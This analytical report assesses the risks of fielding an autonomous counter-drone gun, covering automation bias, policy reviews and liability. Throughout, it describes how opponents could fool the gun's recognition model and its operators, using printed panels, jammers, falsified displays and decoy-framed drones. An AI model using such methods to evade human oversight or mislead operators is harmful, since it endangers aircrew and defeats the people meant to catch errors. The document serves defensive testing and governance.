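A simpler explanation for much of the difference is that the public had more reason to take advice. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing. The cadets' reliance on testing was sensible, but it would also help an opponent who corrupts a well-tested system, because its users already trust it.

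Professionals can become much less accurate when an AI's suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions, supposedly from an AI product, were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

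One difference is that participants in the aircraft study gave their own answer before they saw any advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance, but it does not fully prevent it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants reversed their own identifications of enemies and civilians when a robot disagreed with them at random.

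The gun operator's situation is closer to the radiologists', because the label and the countdown appear together. If he missed wrong labels as often as they did, the annual figure would be between about 0.5 and 0.8 instead of 0.2. That range is probably too high for an operator with live video, since a helicopter is easier to recognise than an abnormality on a mammogram, but it may be too low for one who sees only icons.

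Small design choices can also affect whether operators intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Operators would probably stop a gun less often if they had to give a reason before it accepted the stop command.

Operators' confidence is poor evidence that they would notice an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because their generic checks could not reveal them. At the base, testers could measure the crew's miss rate by inserting false countdowns into ordinary shifts while the gun is disarmed and another weapon covers the area. If the crew misses 10 out of 50, the estimate is 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%.

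A more accurate gun may make its crew less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Training crews to distrust the gun would create the opposite danger, that they reject correct information. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

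### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre argues that militaries should judge an autonomous weapon by the damage it could do before people correct it, as well as by how often it fails. That damage depends on the weapon's power, rate of fire, ammunition and reach, on the time between the failure and the correction, and on how many weapons share the flaw.

If $n$ weapons share a flaw, each engages once every $\tau$ minutes, each has ammunition for $m$ engagements, and people need $T$ minutes to notice the problem and stop them all, the largest possible number of wrong engagements is about

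$$n\times\min\left(m,\frac{T}{\tau}\right)$$

Suppose 12 guns share a flaw, each can engage every two minutes, and people need ten minutes to notice and stop them. With enough ammunition, each gun makes five engagements, for a total of 60. If each carries ammunition for only three, the total is 36. If the bases share reports automatically and cut the response time to four minutes, the total is 24. A false display or a broken stop link would lengthen the response time, so these ways of losing control affect the size of an accident as well as its likelihood.

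The figure of 60 is an upper limit. The base now has about 770 friendly flights a month, or roughly one an hour, so 12 such bases would normally see a total of about two friendly aircraft in ten minutes. The guns could come closer to 60 on a day of mass flying, which is also when an opponent would choose to exploit the flaw.

Scharre contrasts this with human error, arguing that people vary, so thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at once. If each of the 60 shots needed an operator's approval and operators wrongly approved 20% of them, about 12 would go ahead, and probably fewer, because a crew that saw its first mistake would stop. But this protection depends on operators making their mistakes independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research by Knight and Leveson in which teams of programmers worked separately and still made correlated mistakes.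 If every crew saw the same false display, they could approve all 60 shots.

Scharre's account of risk includes probability as well as damage potential, since a very destructive failure may also be very unlikely. Damage potential is easier to measure because testers can time a crew's response. Estimates of probability can vary widely. Scharre recalls that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000.

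### The dispute over human control

Amoroso and colleagues argue that adversarial attacks strengthen the case for human control. Their paper's title refers to a school bus that a model misclassified as an ostrich after small changes that would not have fooled a person. Because they see no available fix for these weaknesses, they want a high standard of human control as a precaution, so that people can serve as a fail-safe.

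The argument works well for a patterned helicopter on live video, but not for a falsified screen or a good decoy, which can fool people too. Amoroso and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They note that if a treaty turned autonomous weapons into decision aids, opponents could still attack the aids, and they call for every possible precaution against such attacks.

They also support a "glass box", which would automatically record and securely store evidence of the operators' part in each engagement. For the gun, that record would have to include the image on the operator's screen and the camera's original recording, because a log of button presses would show that someone had approved a shot but not whether he had been deceived.

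The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is less confident that people can be a fail-safe. Its *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) argues that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, where a fault in one part immediately affects others. Human supervision is a weak safeguard when a machine acts without an immediate order, its operator only partly understands it, and it gives little indication of what it will do next. All three conditions could apply to the gun.

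UNIDIR adds that backup safeguards can cause accidents, because they make a system harder to understand and encourage people to take risks. In the driver-assistance tests described earlier, adding command limits made the simulated driver less effective against one attack, which is consistent with this. UNIDIR also warns that operators may become scapegoats for machines they could not reasonably understand or control.

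The weakness of this position is that "inevitable" does not distinguish a gun that fails every five years from one that fails every 500, and good organisation can greatly reduce the failure rate. Scharre reports that the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme and had lost no certified submarine by the time he wrote. However, he doubts that every military could apply such standards to all its autonomous weapons. The programme was also not designed to protect against an opponent who searches for weaknesses.

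Some people draw the opposite conclusion and favour more autonomy. Removing a weapon's remote link would stop attackers from sending forged commands over it, and removing the operator would prevent errors caused by fatigue or panic. This is a serious argument, because attackers can exploit the link and the crew of the *Vincennes* would have done better to accept their system's identification.

Scharre responds to the argument about links that malware can still arrive during maintenance, and that without a link nobody can take back control. In a hypothetical case, an intruder has a 2% chance per year of making a linked gun fire at friendly aircraft, and the crew stops it after two engagements. The expected number of these engagements is 0.04 a year. Removing the link cuts the chance to 0.5%, but the gun then fires until it runs out of ammunition after 20 engagements, which raises the expected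 number to 0.1 a year. Removing the link would help only if it reduced the chance of a successful attack by a larger factor than it increased the number of engagements per attack. A link that can carry only a stop command may be a better compromise, because an outsider who captured it could stop the gun but could not make it fire.

Automation can also reduce human error without replacing the human veto. Scharre's example is the American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its software creates a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms every target. The gun could work the same way if it waited for approval, so that either the software or the operator could block a shot. The sectors would protect a helicopter only if the software had accurate position data that an intruder on the gun's network could not alter.

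## Deciding whether to field the system, and when to reassess

Once the assessor has an estimate for each outcome, someone has to decide whether to field the gun. By then the testers will have found attacks that still work. The printed panel, for example, succeeds in 20% of approaches even with the size check in place.

### Fix, restrict, accept or refuse

The base can wait for a fix, but testing the corrected model adds to the delay. If the manufacturer delivers the model in five days and the testers fly ten approaches on each of 30 evenings, the base waits about five weeks and needs a rule for using the gun during that time.

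The base can restrict where the gun fires, what it fires at, or how it operates. Suppose the steel stops protect the path that 70% of helicopter flights use. Unintended engagements from ordinary errors then fall by 70%, from 0.01 a year to 0.003. But the group outside the fence can use its panel against helicopters on other routes, so the number it causes may not fall.

A restriction on mode works better here. Whenever a helicopter is in range, the gun could wait for the operator's approval. If each of the 2,000 flights a year spends three minutes in range, the rule applies for 100 hours, or a little over 1% of the year. The control tower should report the helicopter by telephone, because a jammer can silence the transponder. Suppose trials show that the operator wrongly approves 5% of false targets, whereas he failed to stop 20% of false countdowns. With the size check as well, the chance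 that one attempt ends in an unintended engagement is

$$0.5\times0.2\times0.25\times0.05=0.125\%$$

which is an eighth of the original 1%. At 20 attempts a year, the annual figure falls from 0.2 to 0.025.

The base might accept that risk for 90 days. If attempts are spread evenly through the year, the chance of at least one unintended engagement during those 90 days is about 0.6%. If the group makes all 20 attempts within the 90 days, the chance is 2.5%. Over eight consecutive 90-day periods, it reaches about 5% even with evenly spread attempts. The approval should therefore lapse unless someone reviews new evidence and signs again.

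Refusing the gun also puts people at risk, because hostile drones will get through. Suppose one armed drone gets past the base's other defences every two years and kills one person on average. Suppose also, pessimistically, that every unintended engagement brings down a helicopter with four people aboard. The table gives expected deaths per year, assuming 20 panel attacks a year.

| Choice | From hostile drones | From shots at helicopters | Total |
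|---|---|---|---|
| No gun | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Gun as first offered | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Gun with size check and approval rule | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| The same, but hostile drones carry frames | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

On these figures, the base should refuse the gun as first offered and field the restricted one. The number of attempts is still a guess, but the base can decide without an exact value. The gun as first offered is worth having only if the group makes no more than 11 attempts a year, while the restricted gun is worth having at up to 87. The last row shows that an opponent who learns about the size check can cancel the gun's entire benefit.

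### Who may accept the risk

Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a risk's rating on the military safety scale determines who can accept it. A programme manager can accept a low or medium risk. A serious risk must be accepted by the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a high risk by the component acquisition executive, the service's top procurement official. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's users must also formally agree.

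The risk rating depends on the unit of exposure, so the choice of unit affects who signs the risk acceptance. The restricted gun's risk is "high" per year but only "serious" per flight, so rating it per flight moves the decision down one level of authority. Anyone asked to accept a "serious" risk should first check which unit was used.

The safety standard requires programmes to keep a hazard log that records the mitigation measures, the evidence that they work and each acceptance of risk. An entry for an attack also has to describe the opponent. An entry for the panel might look like this.

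| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Gun fires on a friendly helicopter; catastrophic |
| Opponent | Small group outside the fence, with a printed panel and a cheap jammer, on an evening chosen at random |
| Configuration | Software version and fingerprint of the model file; size check on |
| Evidence | Adaptive red team succeeded in 60 of 300 approaches (20%, range 11% to 29%); operator wrongly approved 5% of false targets in trials |
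| Status | Partly mitigated |
| Estimate | 0.125% per attempt; 0.025 a year at 20 attempts; evidence for the number of attempts is weak |
| Restriction | Operator approves every shot while the tower reports a helicopter in range |
| Outside this estimate | Falsified display; a jammer that always works (0.5% per attempt); framed hostile drones, which have their own entry |
| Acceptance | High risk, measured per year; signed by the component acquisition executive, with the users' agreement |
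| Expiry | 90 days after signature; after that, the operator approves every shot |
| Early review | Second mislabelled helicopter within a year; new model or software; theft of a gun; break-in at the supplier; a published attack that fits the gun |

The entry for expiry matters because a gun that simply switched off on day 91 would put the commander under pressure to sign anything.

### What senior reviewers verify

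For most autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 adds one review by senior officials before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

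Before development, reviewers examine the design and plans to verify that the weapon will complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and will otherwise stop or ask the operator. They also verify that the design accounts for risks to "non-targets" and addresses failures through safety engineering, cybersecurity and protection against tampering. The test plans must cover possible enemy action, and the required standard of testing rises with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference.

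Plans are enough at the first stage, but before fielding the testers must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Monitoring must be in place to detect changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. Operators must have an interface they can readily understand and training that covers the weapon's limitations. Lawyers complete a preliminary review at the first stage and a full one before fielding.

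The Department of Defense requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that they fall outside what the reviewers approved. Including countermeasures is unusual and valuable, because an opponent's progress can then end an approval even if the weapon hasn't changed. But the Department does not define "substantially". A better printed panel may not require a new review if the reviewers assumed that opponents would use printed panels in general, but a 2-metre panel plainly falls outside an approval that assumed patterns no larger than a metre. Programmes can reduce such disputes by listing the attacks that each approval assumes.

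In cases of urgent military need, any of these senior officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review. The waiver covers the review requirements but not the separate section on testing.

### Why the gun skips the review but not the tests

A gun that shoots down drones over a staffed base does not go through this review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that target equipment rather than people in local defence of staffed installations against time-critical or saturation attacks. Officials still have to document why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

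The exemption depends on the gun's intended use, not on how easily an opponent can fool it. A commander who wanted the gun to fire at people climbing the fence would need specific approval first.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. Defensive weapons of this type have existed for decades, the targets are machines, and people on the base may die if the gun arrives late. On the other hand, the operator has the least time to judge each target during a saturation attack, and the Patriot batteries that killed friendly aircrew in 2003 were also supervised defensive systems.

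The military must test the weapon, design it to resist adversarial attacks and spoofing, complete a legal review and monitor the weapon after fielding, regardless of how it buys the weapon or whether the Pentagon's test office oversees it. The exemption removes the most senior people who would have asked to see the results. For the gun, the safety standard fills part of that gap because the service's top procurement official must still sign off on a high risk.

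### Monitoring and rapid correction

Since the gun had no senior review, a change in countermeasures cannot trigger a new one. The service that owns it must still watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing, but the programme decides which changes those are.

The base should log every helicopter that the gun accepts as a drone, including those it doesn't target because their transponders reply. Counting only false targets, meaning friendly aircraft that the gun prepares to fire on, would work poorly. Transponders usually reply, so with the size check, the group's 20 attacks a year would produce only one false helicopter target every two years. Ordinary errors cause the gun to accept a helicopter as a drone at most 0.2 times a year, and the group's attacks add two acceptances a year. If the second acceptance within a year triggers a reassessment, ordinary errors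 alone would trigger one in about 2% of years, compared with about 65% of years with the attacks.

No count of this kind would reveal the foreign intelligence service, so against that opponent the base has to rely on news of events elsewhere, such as a break-in at the software supplier or the capture of a similar gun. Somebody has to be responsible for passing that news to the assessor.

A corrected model also needs testing, because the directive requires tests after each software change to confirm that the change has not degraded critical safety features. Even a fix that the manufacturer delivers in a day may therefore take much longer to reach the gun.

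### The American rules in late 2026

The deadline for replacing the directive, set by the White House memorandum NSPM-11, passed on 3 September. No updated directive appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to work from. A new version could exist unpublished, since the Pentagon approved its revised targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to NDTV.

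Any update must fit the White House memorandum's policy that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company or adversary be able to disable or alter a system that troops depend on. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI, some of which may be classified, and it calls for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), calls the memorandum's promises about civil liberties lip service. For adversarial inputs, the memorandum's wording is fairly demanding, but it is unclear whether anyone will enforce it.

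Under Defence Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov. When tests point to low or manageable risk, officials are to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the paperwork continues. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the military's counter-drone work. The department's release, reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, states that the memorandum does not authorise compromises to safety or change the rules for operational use.

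The services may no longer repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". It is unclear whether a new attack counts as a material change, because the gun, its settings and its use can all stay the same while an opponent publishes the design of a panel that fools it. The directive's reference to expected countermeasures suggests that a new attack should count, and the services would do well to put that in writing before an official has to argue for it under a 30-day deadline.

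In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), the task force also becomes a repository for hazard assessments and approved mitigations. A base that discovers the framed drone could warn every other base the same day. But a mistaken assessment could spread just as quickly, and a list of each gun's unmitigated weaknesses would be valuable to the intelligence service.

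Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that it drops references to a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems, including a line about that lawyer helping to coordinate a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's legal adviser. The correction appears to change who handles the legal work but not the safety provisions. Officials must record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction".

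Responsibility for these weapons may move again. Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes guidance for organising it, issued two months after the proposal. When an office closes or moves, someone else needs to take over responsibility for the risks its officials accepted.

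### Fewer people to check

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February. The auditors surveyed officials from ten of these projects, including automatic target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

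These answers support only limited conclusions, because ten projects cannot represent all 378, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The six teams that identified risks may well be the careful ones. The answers about monitoring are the most worrying, because someone has to be responsible for monitoring before the first unusual event.

Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete in April. Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan, so reviewers are assessing weapons against partly unfinished guidance.

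The operational-test office has shrunk too. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it reduced to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He called the lost functions redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Under the directive, this office sets standards for collecting data after fielding and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards for realistic testing. It might never have directly overseen a small purchase like the gun, but the gun's testers would still depend on its standards, and the office now has fewer people to write and update them.

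### Speed and caution

The argument for fielding the gun quickly is that drones are already flying over American bases. Vincent describes a recent surge of unauthorised flights, some reportedly by coordinated swarms, and Hegseth calls small unmanned systems "the defining threat of our time". A base that waits for a perfect gun is undefended in the meantime. In the example above, three months without the gun led to 0.125 expected deaths, compared with 0.04 with the restricted gun. Counting delay as a risk is therefore correct, and repeating an identical review at 40 bases adds little safety. Early use also provides data about the gun's behaviour that no test range can. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine goes further and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, although it also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas.

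The argument for caution is that people in a hurry would be tempted to skip the adaptive tests and the restriction, and only these made fielding the gun safer than having no gun. With the gun as first offered, 0.21 deaths would be expected over the same three months, more than with no gun. The incentives also favour approval. An official who says no must sign an explanation that goes to the task force, and one who says nothing for 30 days will have the delay reported to the secretary's office. An official under that pressure may call a risk "manageable" because the tests were too short to find anything.

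Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". This is largely true for adversarial inputs, since a weapon that an opponent can fool is both less safe and less effective. The conflict is over time, between fielding the system soon and testing it thoroughly. An interim approval can meet both needs if it includes a tested restriction and an expiry date, but without these it is in effect a permanent approval based on less evidence.

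### Britain and NATO

Since 2022, British policy has treated weapons as unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context. People can provide that involvement by setting limits in advance, so the policy would not rule out the gun. In 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, which requires each defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for AI.

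In the British approach, a named duty holder is personally accountable for risk to life and must show that it is tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable". The duty holder can stop adding safeguards only when the next one would cost grossly more than the safety it buys. Leaving out the tower's telephone call would be hard to justify under this test, because the call costs almost nothing and helps reduce the gun's risk. Under the American standard, programmes must also reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level, but only within the limits of cost, schedule and performance, which puts less of the burden of justification on the person who wants to stop adding safeguards.

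In 2021 NATO agreed on six principles for military AI, including reliability and "governability", which means being able to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. NATO cannot approve or forbid a member's weapon, and two allies that endorse the principles can still disagree about whether the same weapon is ready to field.

### Cars, civil AI and the UN talks

Car makers in Europe, Japan and many other places face stricter duties than the gun's manufacturer in one respect. Under United Nations Regulation 155, they cannot get approval for a new type of vehicle without a certified system for managing cyber risk. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the manufacturer must report its monitoring results to the authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed satellite-navigation messages and manipulated sensor data. However, the regulation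 is about cyberattacks, and a patterned road sign does not fit that description well.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers such a sign more directly, requiring high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs designed to make a model err. Under changes that took effect in July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so Article 15 does not cover the gun. If the manufacturer sold the same recognition software to civilian airports, the exclusion would not apply to that version. Road vehicles are also largely outside Article 15, because the Act leaves their requirements to vehicle law.

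No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 they endorsed non-binding guiding principles, one of which calls on developers to consider safeguards against "hacking or data spoofing". The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a binding instrument, but Just Security reported in July that the core goals remained unmet, partly because states disagree about definitions. The expert group was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Even if the conference decided to start negotiations, states would still have to agree on a text by consensus and then ratify it, so a treaty is unlikely to affect this gun for years.

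### Who answers when an opponent caused the error

Suppose the panel and the jammer work, and the gun shoots down a helicopter. The group that attached the panel used the gun to kill, so a court could convict its members much as if they had fired it themselves. Someone on the base's side may also be responsible.

In an armed conflict, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when an opponent has deceived one of their autonomous guns. But many of the relevant duties concern conduct, such as taking all feasible precautions to verify a target. A state whose gun hit a civilian helicopter might have broken no rule if its people made a reasonable mistake on the information they had. An opponent's deception can excuse an error that nobody could reasonably have prevented. That defence is much weaker if the panel was already in the hazard log and the state's people ignored the restriction.

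Individuals are harder to convict because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and an operator who honestly believed his screen showed a drone had neither. Commanders are responsible for crimes by subordinates they failed to control, but a gun is not a subordinate, and if the operator committed no crime, there may be none to attribute to the commander. Just Security describes a related gap, in which a commander approves a swarm attack on a tank formation, the formation scatters, and the swarm hunts the tanks individually. It is unclear whether or how the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike. Negligence under military law is a more realistic charge, for instance against an officer who kept the gun running after the 90 days expired.

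If an unintended engagement kills the base's own crew, the law of armed conflict offers their families little, since it chiefly protects civilians and people in enemy hands. Since *Feres v. United States* (1950), American courts have barred service members from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a manufacturer can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A company that hides a failed red-team test from the government therefore risks losing this defence.

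Civil law in Europe is stricter. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by exploiting a security weakness. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective. If the panel had caused a defective car to injure someone, the carmaker could not reduce its liability just by blaming the person who printed the panel.

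In each of these settings, much depends on who knew about the weakness and what they did about it. Officials therefore have a reason to keep the hazard log vague, because a frank entry could later be evidence against the person who signed it. But a frank entry also protects a signatory who tested the gun properly, set a sensible restriction and enforced it.
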